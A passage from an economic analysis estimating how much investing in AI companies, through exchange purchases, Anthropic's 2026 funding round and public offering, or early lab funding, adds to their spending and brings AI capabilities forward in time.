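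Most of this saving goes to the other shareholders, who keep a slightly larger part of the company. The saving adds to AI work only if Alphabet hires more people or pays less of its employees' wages in cash. If a tenth of the saving went into hiring, that would add 0.09 cents to b.

Alphabet also plans to cover a cash cost of this pay by selling new shares on the exchange. When employees receive their shares, Alphabet keeps some of them and pays the employees' tax in cash. It expects to spend about $30 billion on this in 2026. So most of the $40 billion that it planned to raise gradually was for tax rather than data centres. Without the sale, though, Alphabet would have had to find that $30 billion elsewhere.

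### Managers who care about the share price

Managers often own shares in their company and may lose their jobs if the price falls too far, so they have a reason to do whatever investors reward. Investors have not always rewarded AI spending in 2026. In July, Alphabet raised its forecast for capital spending, the money it puts into buildings and equipment. Its shares dipped, Kataria (2026) reports in *Alphabet postQ*. They fell more in October, after results showed that capital spending exceeded the cash from Alphabet's operations. Estimates of the market value lost during the day ranged from $480 billion to $511 billion.

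AI spending was not the only cause. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) notes that Google Search revenue grew by 12% when analysts expected 15%. But a manager who cared only about the next quarter's share price would have had good reason to promise less spending. Alphabet instead repeated that its capital spending would increase significantly in 2027.

Investors can try to use managers' interest in the price. Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier (2024), in *Socially Responsible Divestment*, model a company that harms others and a large investor who cares about both profit and the harm. The company's manager can take an action that reduces the harm but also lowers the company's value. The investor chooses between two strategies:

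1. If the investor refuses the shares whatever the manager does, their price falls, so the company raises less money and grows less. But the manager gains nothing by reducing the harm.
2. If the investor promises to buy shares once the manager acts, the price will rise and reward the manager. But the company can then raise more money, and it still does some harm as it grows.

Buying shares only if a company acts to reduce its harm is better than excluding the company when that action is effective enough. Edmans and colleagues suggest that exclusion may suit makers of controversial weapons, who can do little to reduce the harm, while conditional buying may suit fossil fuel companies, which can develop clean energy. If a manager cares a lot about the share price, the investor needs to buy fewer shares to persuade the manager to act.

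An AI company could also take corrective actions, such as testing its models more thoroughly before release, but investors would have to see whether it had done so. In the model, if the signal of corrective action is less reliable, the investor has to promise a larger reward, and exclusion becomes more attractive. The promise also has to be believable. An investor who cares only about harm has no reason to buy shares once the manager has acted, because buying helps the company expand. The promise is easier to believe if the investor also cares somewhat about profit.

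Buying $10,000 of Nvidia shares at most slightly rewards the company's managers for whatever they were already doing. It can't reward safety in particular, because the buyer hasn't promised anything and the managers don't know why the price moved.

Divestment can even backfire because of how managers are paid. Davies and Van Wesep point out in *The unintended consequences of divestment* (2018) that most pay contracts reward long-run profits and share returns. A divestment campaign lowers today's share price, but long-run profits need not fall if the company ignores the campaign. Suppose an executive receives $10 million of shares each year. At $100 a share, that is 100,000 shares. If a campaign pushes the price down to $90, the executive gets about 111,000 shares, which are worth $11.1 million when the price recovers to $100.

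Davies and Van Wesep studied executives who ran likely divestment targets in 2015. Even large price changes would have left most of them no richer or poorer, and most of the others would have gained from divestment. This removes much of the reason to expect executives' pay to make b large. It doesn't mean that buying AI shares slows AI down, because a low share price can still make it harder for a company to raise money.

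### What researchers found at ordinary companies

Companies tend to invest more after their shares have risen, but this alone is weak evidence about b. If a chip designer wins a big order, its share price will rise and it will hire more engineers, even if the managers never look at the price.

In *The Stock Market and Investment: Is the Market a Sideshow?* (1990), Morck, Shleifer and Vishny gave several reasons why share prices and investment could move together. The market may only reflect what managers already know, in which case b, the effect of share prices on spending, is zero. Managers may also learn something from the price, or be misled by it. A high price may make finance cheaper, or a low price may make managers afraid to invest.

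Morck and colleagues tested whether share returns help explain a company's investment after accounting for growth in its sales and cash flow. The returns explained only a little more. The researchers concluded that the stock market might have some influence on investment but was not central to it.

An average over all companies can hide a large effect on a few. Baker, Stein and Wurgler (2003), in *When Does the Market Matter?*, argue that the share price should matter most to companies that have to issue shares to pay for their next project. If such a company's shares are underpriced, it has to sell them at a bad price or give up the project. A company with plenty of cash can go ahead without issuing any. If its shares are overpriced, it can sell some and put the money in the bank.

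Baker and colleagues ranked US companies by how much they seemed to depend on issuing new shares, based on their cash flow, cash reserves, dividends and debt. Investment was almost three times as sensitive to share prices in the most dependent fifth as in the least dependent fifth. Each extra dollar of market value went with roughly three cents of extra capital spending a year at the most dependent companies and roughly one cent at the least dependent.

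These are the most direct estimates of b, but they are probably too high for a purchase that reveals nothing new about the company, because some of the higher spending must be due to the good news that raised the price. Baker and colleagues tried to isolate mispricing by checking which companies' shares later did badly, since these had probably been too expensive. Dependent companies again responded more. This is better evidence that the two groups differ than it is for the exact number of cents.

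Gormsen and Huber's work on hurdle rates is another reason to expect a small response. Hurdle rates move with the cost of capital, but by much less than one for one. As financing became cheaper over the first two decades of this century, companies lowered their hurdle rates by less than their cost of capital fell, so the average gap between the two widened.

Their finding allows a rough check on b. Take a company worth $4 trillion that spends $200 billion a year on buildings and equipment, and suppose its market value rises by 1%, or $40 billion:

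1. With a duration of 40 years, the return that shareholders require falls by 2.5 basis points.
2. Suppose managers pass on 30% of this. The hurdle rate falls by 0.75 basis points.
3. Suppose a hurdle rate one percentage point lower would raise capital spending by 10%, or $20 billion. A fall of 0.75 basis points then raises it by $150 million.
4. Dividing $150 million by $40 billion gives a b of about 0.4 cents.

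The 30% and the 10% are assumptions. b would be zero if managers never changed the hurdle rate and 1.25 cents if they passed on the whole change. Still, the result is the same order of magnitude as the one cent that Baker and colleagues found for companies with plenty of cash.

### Whether Big Tech has enough cash to ignore its share price

In 2023, Mowshowitz argued that Big Tech companies other than Meta had too much cash for share prices to matter. Others replied in 2026 that big technology companies now borrow heavily to build data centres, so a higher share price could let them build more.

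The companies' finances have changed a lot since 2023. Fitzgerald calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had a combined free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) of $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. The figures for Microsoft's quarter come from Radar Digital's *Microsoft issues US$ 25 billion in bonds after exit offer* (2026).

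| Company | Capital spending, third quarter | Plan for 2026 | Free cash flow in the quarter | Outside money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion | About $81 billion of notes and up to $85 billion of shares |
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | About $220 billion | Negative | Bonds in several currencies |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion | Negative | About $109 billion of bonds outstanding and $37.5 billion of new shares |
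| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $170 billion | Positive | $25 billion of bonds |

So some of these companies can no longer pay for AI from their own cash and have plenty left. But heavy borrowing doesn't prove that they would spend less if their shares were cheaper.

In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet spent $9.1 billion more than its operations brought in. It bought back no shares and raised $41.1 billion, more than four times the gap, with $28.7 billion from notes and $12.4 billion from new shares. Over the first nine months of the year, its operations brought in $127 billion and it spent $132 billion on buildings and equipment, so it could have paid for nearly all of these without outside money.

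Mowshowitz's argument will probably fit Alphabet's spending less well next year than it has in the past. Gerut reports that Alphabet's capital spending is expected to reach $300 billion in 2027. Its operations generated $174 billion in the year to March 2026. If they generated the same amount in 2027, Alphabet would have to find another $126 billion from its reserves, lenders or shareholders.

The October fall in Alphabet's shares is a poor test. If b is one cent, a loss of $500 billion should cut yearly spending by $5 billion, but outsiders could easily miss such a cut because Alphabet's forecast for 2026 covers a range of $10 billion. Alphabet had also confirmed the forecast before most of the fall, and at the end of September it had already committed to $924 billion of future purchases. A change in the share price may take years to affect spending that managers have already promised.

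Microsoft is closer to what Mowshowitz described. The Chinese financial site 金融界's *微软(MSFT.US)终于动用债券市场* (2026) quotes Microsoft's statement that the $25 billion might pay for capital spending, acquisitions, share buybacks or debt repayment. A company that can use borrowed money to buy back shares probably isn't short of money for data centres. A credit analyst quoted in EconoTimes' *Microsoft can fund more AI spending with debt, Robert Schiffman says* (2026) also thinks Microsoft can borrow while maintaining AI spending and shareholder payouts. Microsoft did lower its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion in October, but it did so because suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

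Nvidia needs even less outside money for equipment, because it pays other companies to make its chips and its customers build most of the data centres. It is less clear whether Amazon needs outside money. Its free cash flow is negative and it expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, but its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors, "We can fund this plan."

Meta depends more on outside money. The rating agency S&P expects Meta to have a cash deficit of $71 billion in 2027 and has warned that it may lower Meta's credit rating, according to an article in the Israeli newspaper Globes (פדובה, 2026, *הנתון שמסביר מה מבהיל כל כך את וול סטריט*). If lenders become more cautious, Meta will have to sell more shares or build less, and its share price will affect that choice. Oracle has been borrowing along with much larger companies, so it may be in a similar position.

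SpaceX's AI business depends on outside money far more than these companies do. In the second quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $2.6 billion, lost $1.3 billion from its operations and spent $15.8 billion on buildings and equipment. The rest of SpaceX, its lenders or its shareholders have to fund nearly all of that spending. 金融界 notes that CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI developers, has also borrowed to build more data centres.

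### A range for b

The table gives b in cents of extra spending a year per extra dollar of market value.

| Kind of company | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash-rich, such as Microsoft or Nvidia | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Dependent on outside finance, such as CoreWeave or SpaceX's AI business | 0.5 | 2 | 10 |

For a cash-rich company, the high value is roughly what Baker and colleagues found for the companies that depended least on issuing new shares. The middle value is lower because part of their estimate reflects good news rather than the effect of share prices. This middle value is also close to the result of the hurdle-rate calculation. The true value could easily be zero if managers keep their hurdle rates fixed and would have built the same data centres anyway. It could be slightly negative for a company that keeps buying back its shares.

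For a dependent company, the middle value is two cents, which is the three cents Baker and colleagues found, reduced by a third, again to allow for good news. The low value is for a company that raises a fixed sum in dollars regardless of its share price, or that can't get chips any faster with more money. The high value would fit a company that sells a tenth of its shares every year and spends all the proceeds. Few companies do this for long, but a young AI company might for a year or two.

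Alphabet and Meta fall between the two groups. About 0.5 cents seems reasonable for Alphabet and 1 cent for Meta, and both values could rise in 2027 if spending grows as planned. All of these values are far above the online commenter's guess for Microsoft, which included only interest on debt.

If m is 0.5, its middle value, a lasting $10,000 purchase of shares on the exchange would lead a cash-rich company to spend about $15 more a year and a dependent company about $100 more.

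## Estimating what an investor adds to a lab's funding round or public offering

An investor who buys new shares gives the company cash, so each dollar can add much more to the company's spending than a dollar spent on the exchange, which typically adds a cent or less a year. A dollar of new shares adds a full dollar if nobody else would have supplied the money and the company spends all of it. The amount depends on displacement (d), which is the fraction of the money that others would have supplied anyway, and on the fraction of the additional cash that the company spends (s). For an ordinary order in Anthropic's public offering, d was probably about 0.95. For the company's first investors, it may have been 0.5 or lower.

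### Why private companies leave more room

People who invest to do good and people who fear AI both need to estimate how much their money changes what a company achieves, though the first group wants a large effect and the second hopes for none. In a 2019 talk in London, John Halstead, then head of applied research at the charity Founders Pledge, complained that many people who invest to do good never ask what the company would have achieved without them.

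Halstead considers venture capital more promising than large public markets, because few investors know about each opportunity and so few can step in. The effect should be largest for a company close to running out of money, since a single investor may then decide whether it survives.

*When Can Impact Investing Create Real Impact?* (Brest and Born, 2013) lists reasons why a sound company can fail to raise money. Investors may know too little about it, think the deal is too small to be worth studying, or see no way to sell the shares later. Anthropic no longer has any of these problems, but both it and DeepMind had some of them when they started, because few investors could judge research on general AI and neither company had a product.

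Brest and Born also distinguish investors who accept a lower return to support a company from those who want the full market return. An investor who accepts a worse deal than anyone else would adds something, but not necessarily more cash for the lab. Suppose a lab is selling a fixed number of shares, and one investor pays $1 billion for them when the next-best offer was $900 million. The additional capital is $100 million, so d is 0.9. But if the lab wants exactly $1 billion and the other investor would have supplied it in return for more shares, d is 1. The lab gets the same cash either way, and the only difference is that its founders and staff would have owned less of it under the other investor's offer.

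### Displacement in Anthropic's public offering

The easiest check is whether investors wanted more shares than the company was selling. Orders for Anthropic's offering were about twice the available shares at the end of 10 November, the first day of marketing, and close to seven times by 15 November, according to *Anthropic IPO orders near 7 times supply, beating SpaceX’s pace* (Dina, 2026). The banks turned away institutions in mainland China and Hong Kong. People familiar with the sale said that some buyers would get fewer shares than they expected (*Anthropic’s IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources*, The Straits Times, 2026). If one of these buyers had withdrawn, the banks could easily have given its shares to another.

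Order books exaggerate demand, though. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders*, warns that the orders were nonbinding and padded. An investor who expects to receive a sixth of an order has a reason to ask for six times the shares it wants. Even if four fifths of the orders were padding, the remaining $100 billion would have covered the $81 billion basic offering.

Displacement was probably not quite 1, because strong demand also changed the amount Anthropic raised. AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026) reports that Anthropic increased the number of shares by about 19% and set the price above its planned range of $70 to $78. These changes allow a rough upper limit on the effect of one buyer:

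1. At the middle of the planned range, the shares listed in Anthropic's draft prospectus, including the banks' option, would have brought the company about $68.5 billion. It received $91.6 billion, or about $23 billion more.
2. Orders grew from about $120 billion on the first day to nearly $500 billion. If the extra $380 billion of orders caused the whole increase, each dollar of orders added about 6 cents.
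3. Buyers received about 19 cents of shares for each dollar they ordered. Each dollar they actually invested therefore added about 32 cents (6 / 19), which makes d about 0.68.

The true d was almost certainly higher. The Straits Times notes that some companies set cautious terms at first because they expect demand to push up the final figure, so Anthropic may have expected from the start to raise far more than $68.5 billion.

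The price multiplier m offers another way to estimate d. If a buyer withdraws and the company still sells the same number of shares, the price has to fall slightly. With an m of 0.5, each dollar of lost demand lowers Anthropic's market value by 50 cents. Anthropic sold about 8% of its shares in the offering, so its proceeds would fall by 8% of 50 cents, or 4 cents, which makes d 0.96. With an m of 2.5, d would be about 0.8. Both estimates of d already include the extra proceeds from a higher offer price, so m·b should exclude those proceeds.

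The shares opened at $111.50 the next day, so the banks probably could have charged more than $83. This is a reason to expect one missing order would have changed the price even less. A middle value of 0.95 for d allows for some effect on the offering's size as well as its price.

### Early money

The case for low displacement is strongest when a lab is young. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has warned about AI for many years, invested early in DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. In 2021 he led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million. Tallinn hoped to promote safety from inside the labs, but in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023), he concluded that this strategy had largely failed.

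An investor with Tallinn's aims should hope that d is close to 1. If others would have supplied the same money, Tallinn gained some influence without speeding up the lab, and perhaps took the place of someone who cared less about safety. If nobody else would have, he helped a lab exist that might one day build something dangerous.

It isn't obvious which of these happened. DeepMind's founders have said investors were hard to find around 2010, when few people took general AI seriously. Anthropic's founders had held senior positions at OpenAI and knew several wealthy people who worried about AI, so they could probably have raised $124 million without Tallinn, though maybe more slowly. But people often follow an investor they trust. If each dollar from a lead investor brings in another dollar that would otherwise have gone elsewhere, the company gains two dollars and d is −1.

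Anthropic's next round, announced in April 2022, raised $580 million. About $500 million came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and people connected with it. (Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* dates FTX's investment to 2021 and puts the stake at roughly 8%.) The $500 million was about four times what Anthropic had raised in its first round, and the company still had no product. Few investors would have put in that much on similar terms.

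But other funding soon became available. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and Amazon began investing in 2023, with early instalments that totalled around $8 billion according to Fortune (2026). Without FTX, Anthropic might have trained its first models more slowly for a year or so, or accepted money from a large technology company sooner. If there was an even chance that others would have supplied the $500 million in time, d was 0.5 and the additional capital was $250 million. Anthropic would have spent nearly all of it within a few years, since it had little other income.

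FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Institutional buyers paid $884 million for its Anthropic shares in 2024, according to Augment, and none of that money went to Anthropic.

These cases are easier to judge in hindsight. Most young companies that struggle to find money never become important, so an investor who rescues one has little effect on AI even if d is zero. The expected effect of investing in a new lab today is therefore the possible effect multiplied by the chance that the lab will matter. Money for a new lab is more likely to be additional than money for Anthropic, but less likely to fund frontier work.

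### Late money

On 28 May 2026, Anthropic announced a $65 billion Series H round at a valuation of $965 billion. The investment fund GIC lists itself and five others as co-leaders, followed by 18 other significant investors. Cloud companies had already promised $15 billion of the money, so about $50 billion was new.

Investors accepted a much higher price than they had paid in February, when they valued Anthropic at $380 billion. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that institutions put more than $90 billion into the company between January and the start of June. Afterwards Anthropic had "more money than it can spend", according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*.

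Suppose someone had kept $1 billion out of this round and nobody had replaced it at once. Anthropic could have raised the missing $1 billion in November by selling fewer shares, because the share price was higher by then. At worst, it would have had $1 billion less for six months, during which it held more than $100 billion. A value of 0.95 for d seems reasonable here too, and could be too low for a small investor.

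The other labs have found it almost as easy to raise money. In January 2026 xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion after aiming for $15 billion, so losing one ordinary investor would have made little difference. In February OpenAI announced $110 billion from only three companies: Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. Each promised at least $30 billion, which would take longer to replace than $30 million. If one of them had withdrawn, other investors might also have suspected that it had found a problem. Displacement was therefore probably lower for these three companies than for a fund that invested a small amount in xAI.

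### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Some investors also sell chips, memory or computing power to the labs. Nvidia bought about $10 billion of the shares Anthropic sold privately in November. Augment reports that the memory makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix took part in the Series H.

A supplier gets some of its money back when the lab spends it. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion, the lab spends all of it on Nvidia's chips, and the chips cost Nvidia $3 billion to make. Nvidia has in effect paid $3 billion for shares worth $10 billion, provided that it couldn't have sold the chips to anyone else. A supplier may therefore agree to a price that would put off other investors, and the amount it pays above what they would pay is additional capital. In November, though, the suppliers paid the same $83 a share as everyone else, and plenty of others wanted to buy at that price. Chips were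 also scarce then, so Nvidia probably could have sold the chips to other customers.

A supplier that invests in a lab may add to its progress through supplies rather than cash. A lab that can't get enough chips benefits if the investor supplies it sooner. But if the chips would otherwise have gone to another lab, the investment changes only who uses them. It increases the industry's total computing power if it gives the supplier the confidence to build more factories or data centres. An ordinary investor who puts in $10,000 supplies no chips, so none of this raises the estimate of what they add.

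### Whether Anthropic spends the extra cash

Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as showing that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, perhaps because Mowshowitz also counted longer-term investments. *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) notes that, among companies other than banks, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had larger reserves than Anthropic at the end of June.

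On Mowshowitz's figures, Anthropic has used up $10 billion of the $141 billion, or about 7%. This isn't a reliable estimate of s, because about two thirds of the money arrived in the first half of 2026 and Anthropic had hardly had time to spend it. A better approach is to compare its reserves with the bills it expects.

Anthropic mostly rents its computers, so its own capital spending is small. Tully reports $482 million for the first half of 2026. Its future commitments are far larger. Mowshowitz put those for computing at roughly $800 billion in October, and expects it to need more. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports that an amended filing of 2 November listed $895.4 billion for purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing. A week later the total was $900.9 billion, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute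 Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) explains when the payments fall due.

| Period | Commitments |
|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $449 billion |

Anthropic could therefore have covered the first year's costs almost twice with the $131 billion it had before the public offering. It also had revenue running at $81 billion a year by the end of October. The $117 billion it raised in November, after fees, will hardly change what it can afford before late 2027. For a dollar invested now, s is probably low in the first year, perhaps 0.1.

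The cash could matter much more after that. If revenue stayed at $81 billion a year, Anthropic would take in about $344 billion from October 2026 to the end of 2030. Together with its earlier reserves of $131 billion, it would have $475 billion, just $24 billion more than its commitments for those years. That $24 billion would have to cover staff and all other costs, so the money from the offering could prevent cuts. If revenue doubled instead, Anthropic could meet the same commitments without the offering, and extra cash would raise spending only if managers decided to do more.

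Slow growth is a danger because many customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Anthropic could also escape some of its own commitments. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the total, about a quarter, is conditional or comes with a right to terminate. Investors' cash is most likely to affect spending on these commitments. Anthropic has to pay most of the rest anyway, so money that goes towards it adds to spending only if the company would otherwise have failed to pay.

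Cash can influence a company's plans before it is spent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company must reserve computing power years before it knows its revenue. To avoid committing to too much, it plans for growth so slow that there is only about a 10% chance of doing worse. Suppose that in this slow-growth case it would have $200 billion of revenue for computing by 2030, and that it holds $130 billion in cash. It could then safely commit to $330 billion, and raising another $10 billion would let it commit to $340 billion. The extra $10 billion might stay in the bank until 2029, but s would eventually be 1.

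This reasoning applies only if cash limits Anthropic's commitments. The supply of chips and electricity may limit them instead. In the third quarter, Anthropic paid for $5 billion of computing power at short notice, at a much higher price than under its long contracts. That suggests capacity was scarce, but also that a company with enough cash can still buy some.

A middle estimate of s by the end of 2030 is about 0.5. It could be close to 1 if revenue disappoints or managers plan as Amodei describes, and close to 0.1 if revenue keeps growing quickly. Tully reports that Anthropic has started to buy chips for some data centres, where previously its partners bought them and charged rent. This would raise s, because chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data centre's cost, and buyers have to pay for them much earlier than tenants do.

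The table combines these judgements with the displacement estimates. It treats p as roughly 1 and leaves out later effects through the share price.

| Investment | d | s in the first year | s in the long run | Extra spending per dollar in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTX in Anthropic, 2022 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 50 cents |
| Small part of the Series H, May 2026 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.5 cents |
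| Order in the public offering, November 2026 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.5 cents |

The estimate in the last row could be as low as zero or as high as 30 cents (if d = 0.7 and s = 1). Most of that range comes from uncertainty about d, and Anthropic's bankers may be the only people who could narrow it much.

### How a high valuation helps with later funding

A funding round also sets a share price. Investors in the next round start from that price, and recruits use it to judge job offers that include shares. Because a private lab has no exchange price, its latest round has more influence than any single trade in a listed company's shares.

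The price also affects the accounts of companies that already own part of the lab. Amazon valued its stake in Anthropic at about $74 billion in April, based on the $380 billion round. At the Series H price, the stake would be worth roughly $175 billion. Augment cites a report that such revaluations produced about half of the recent AI profit gains at Amazon and Google. The revaluations brought in no cash, but higher reported profits may make Amazon's and Google's own investors more willing to pay for data centres.

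Lenders to Anthropic's suppliers probably care about its finances too. According to the prospectus, as quoted by AsiaOne, some suppliers need outside financing to buy chips and build capacity, and the capacity could arrive late or not at all if this financing became more expensive. A bank that lends for a data centre wants to know that the tenant can keep paying for years. Anthropic's reserves may therefore help a supplier borrow and build now, even if Anthropic doesn't draw on them until 2029. The estimate of s leaves out this effect because the supplier does the spending.

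Gompers and Lerner (2000), in *Money Chasing Deals?*, studied what happened when investors put more money into American venture capital funds. Doubling these inflows led to valuations 7% to 21% higher for the young companies the funds invested in, but the companies were no more likely to succeed. Much of the extra money seems to have gone toward paying higher prices for the same opportunities.

*Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) found a larger effect on what gets funded. Companies first funded when venture capital was plentiful were less likely to go public, but those that did were worth more on their first day of trading and had more patents. This is probably because investors with plenty of money try riskier and more original ideas. *Financing Risk and Innovation* (2017), by the same economists, models investors who avoid original companies because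 they fear that nobody will fund the next stage.

That fear is especially relevant to a new AI lab, which may need a few hundred million dollars to start and many billions soon after. Its first investors can be more confident after seeing others put $65 billion into Anthropic. A large round could therefore help labs that received none of the money. But both findings about real companies come from ordinary start-ups, most of which raised a tiny fraction of what a frontier lab needs.

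An investor who accepts the offered price can claim little credit for the signal it gives, because the lead investors negotiate that price. They also have other evidence of the company's value. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $81 billion in October, which alone would have persuaded many people that the company was worth more. If a $10,000 order changes the price only slightly, it changes the signal no more than that.

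### Whether rivals respond by raising more

Some people worry that a large round at one lab pushes the others to raise and spend more. The labs do worry about falling behind. Amodei has said that Anthropic could lose customers to competitors if it runs short of computing power. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. A manager at another lab who believes something similar would have a reason to match Anthropic's computing power.

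The timing of the rounds seems at first to fit this worry. Anthropic announced its $65 billion round on 28 May and its plan to go public on 1 June. That same month, Alphabet announced its plan to raise $80 billion. OpenAI said on 8 June that it had recently filed confidentially for its own offering, and SpaceX completed the prospectus for its $75 billion sale on 12 June, according to Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

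But companies need months to prepare sales of this size, so they can't have planned them in response to an announcement a week earlier. They may have anticipated one another's plans. Rising computing costs and eager investors also gave them the same reasons to raise money. Rivals would probably have raised most of this money anyway, in which case Anthropic's round affected at most the timing.

One lab's offering could make it harder for another to raise money. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* (2026) reports that some analysts expected the first lab to go public to have a decisive advantage, because there might not be enough demand for two offerings. By July, OpenAI had reportedly put off its offering until 2027 (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, 2026), though it may have had other reasons. About $400 billion of orders for Anthropic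 shares also went unfilled, so even allowing for investors who ordered more than they wanted, investors don't seem to have run out of money for AI.

Another objection is that extra money for one lab mostly takes researchers and chips from its rivals. Factories can't make many more advanced chips within a year, so if Anthropic raises another $1 billion and spends it on renting computers, the price of computing power rises and someone else rents less. If that customer is OpenAI, the industry as a whole may gain almost nothing, but AI labs do gain computing power if it is a bank or a film studio. Over several years, higher prices should also lead suppliers to build more.

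Halstead makes a similar point about Facebook: what the company added depends on which other social network would have taken its place. Anthropic's customers could often use OpenAI's models instead, and in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra already had a larger share of the business spending tracked by the payments company Ramp than Anthropic's Claude Fable did. A dollar that helps Anthropic win a customer may therefore reduce OpenAI's revenue, which may leave OpenAI less to spend on research. OpenAI may also respond by spending more to win the customer back.

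These effects work in opposite directions, and nobody has measured them for AI labs. An extra dollar of spending at one lab might raise the industry's total by as little as 50 cents, if the lab mostly takes resources from rivals, or as much as $1.20, if rivals try to keep up. Both figures are guesses, but the lower half of the range seems more likely while chips are scarce.

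## Turning extra spending into time, with four worked estimates

Extra spending speeds up AI only to the extent that it pays for research and training that wouldn't otherwise have happened. Four more numbers convert dollars into time:

Years gained = extra spending × f × k ÷ (R × g)

| Symbol | Meaning | Central value |
|---|---|---|
| f | The fraction of the extra spending that goes to frontier research and training | 0.2 to 0.6, depending on the company |
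| k | The fraction of that money that adds to the labs' combined research, after price rises and losses to rivals | 0.5 |
| R | What frontier labs together spend each year on computing for research and training | $100 billion |
| g | The yearly growth rate of their computing power, continuously compounded | 1.39 (fourfold growth) |

With these values of R and g, an extra $1 million of frontier research brings later capabilities forward by just under four minutes, and an extra $1 billion by 63 hours.

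### How much of the money goes to research

A lab needs computing power to serve its customers and to do research. Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Most of it went to research and development, and probably less than a third to serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). The research group Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on computing for research and $2.7 billion on computing for customers. By that estimate, computing for research made up 60% of Anthropic's computing spending and 42% of its total spending.

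AI companies spend only a small part of their research computing budgets on the training runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research computing in 2024, but only about $500 million on these final runs. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that OpenAI never released. The final runs' share was 12% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% at its rival MiniMax. Comparing extra money with the cost of a final run therefore overestimates the money's effect several times over.

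An f of 0.6 seems reasonable for a new investor's money at a frontier lab. This is above 42% because customers' payments should cover the cost of serving them, leaving more of investors' cash for research.

At a large listed company, f is lower. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably served smaller developers and recommendation systems, such as the one behind Instagram. If frontier labs use 40% of a new data centre and spend 60% of that on research, f is 0.24.

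R is harder to estimate because Google and Meta don't publish their labs' costs. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at almost $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion in 2026, which brings the total for the two to about $90 billion. At the end of 2025 they had 15–20% of the world's AI computing power and all five labs had perhaps 40%, so the five may spend about twice as much as these two, or $180 billion. If 60% of that pays for research, R is a little over $100 billion. The true figure could easily be half or twice as much.

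### How more computing power brings capabilities forward

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, connect computing power to what AI can do. They measure progress by the time horizon, which is the length of software task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that this doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Labs' computing power also grew exponentially over those years. The argument has four steps:

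1. A model's time horizon Y depends on its training computing power C multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms A, so Y = F(AC).
2. Algorithms improve faster when researchers have more computing power E for experiments, though ideas may get harder to find. In symbols, dA/dt is proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ.
3. If E grows at a steady rate, A soon settles into growing at λ/β times that rate.
4. Y has also grown at a steady rate, which is possible only if each 1% increase in AC raises Y by the same percentage. The growth of the time horizon is then proportional to the growth of computing power. If one halves, so does the other.

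Whitfill and his co-authors checked the last step with two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which has several sizes that share the same algorithms. When plotted against computing power on logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose almost in a straight line across a roughly ten-thousandfold range, with some levelling off at the top. They consider this consistent with the theory but not decisive.

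The same rule converts a small increase in computing power into time. If computing power quadruples every year, as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's has, it grows by 1% every 2.6 days. Labs with 1% more than they would otherwise have had are therefore about 2.6 days ahead. One percent of R is $1 billion, so an extra $1 billion puts labs about 63 hours ahead.

The lead shrinks as the industry grows. If labs' spending quadrupled every year, the same extra $1 million a year would give a quarter of the previous year's lead. Even if each year's lead added to the ones before, all the later years together would add only a third of the first year's lead.

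Money a lab keeps until 2028 or 2029 also buys less time. Anthropic's existing commitments for October 2027 to December 2030 average about $117 billion a year, three times what it now spends on computing. If R triples too, and computing power then grows 2.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, $1 billion of research gives about 32 hours instead of 63.

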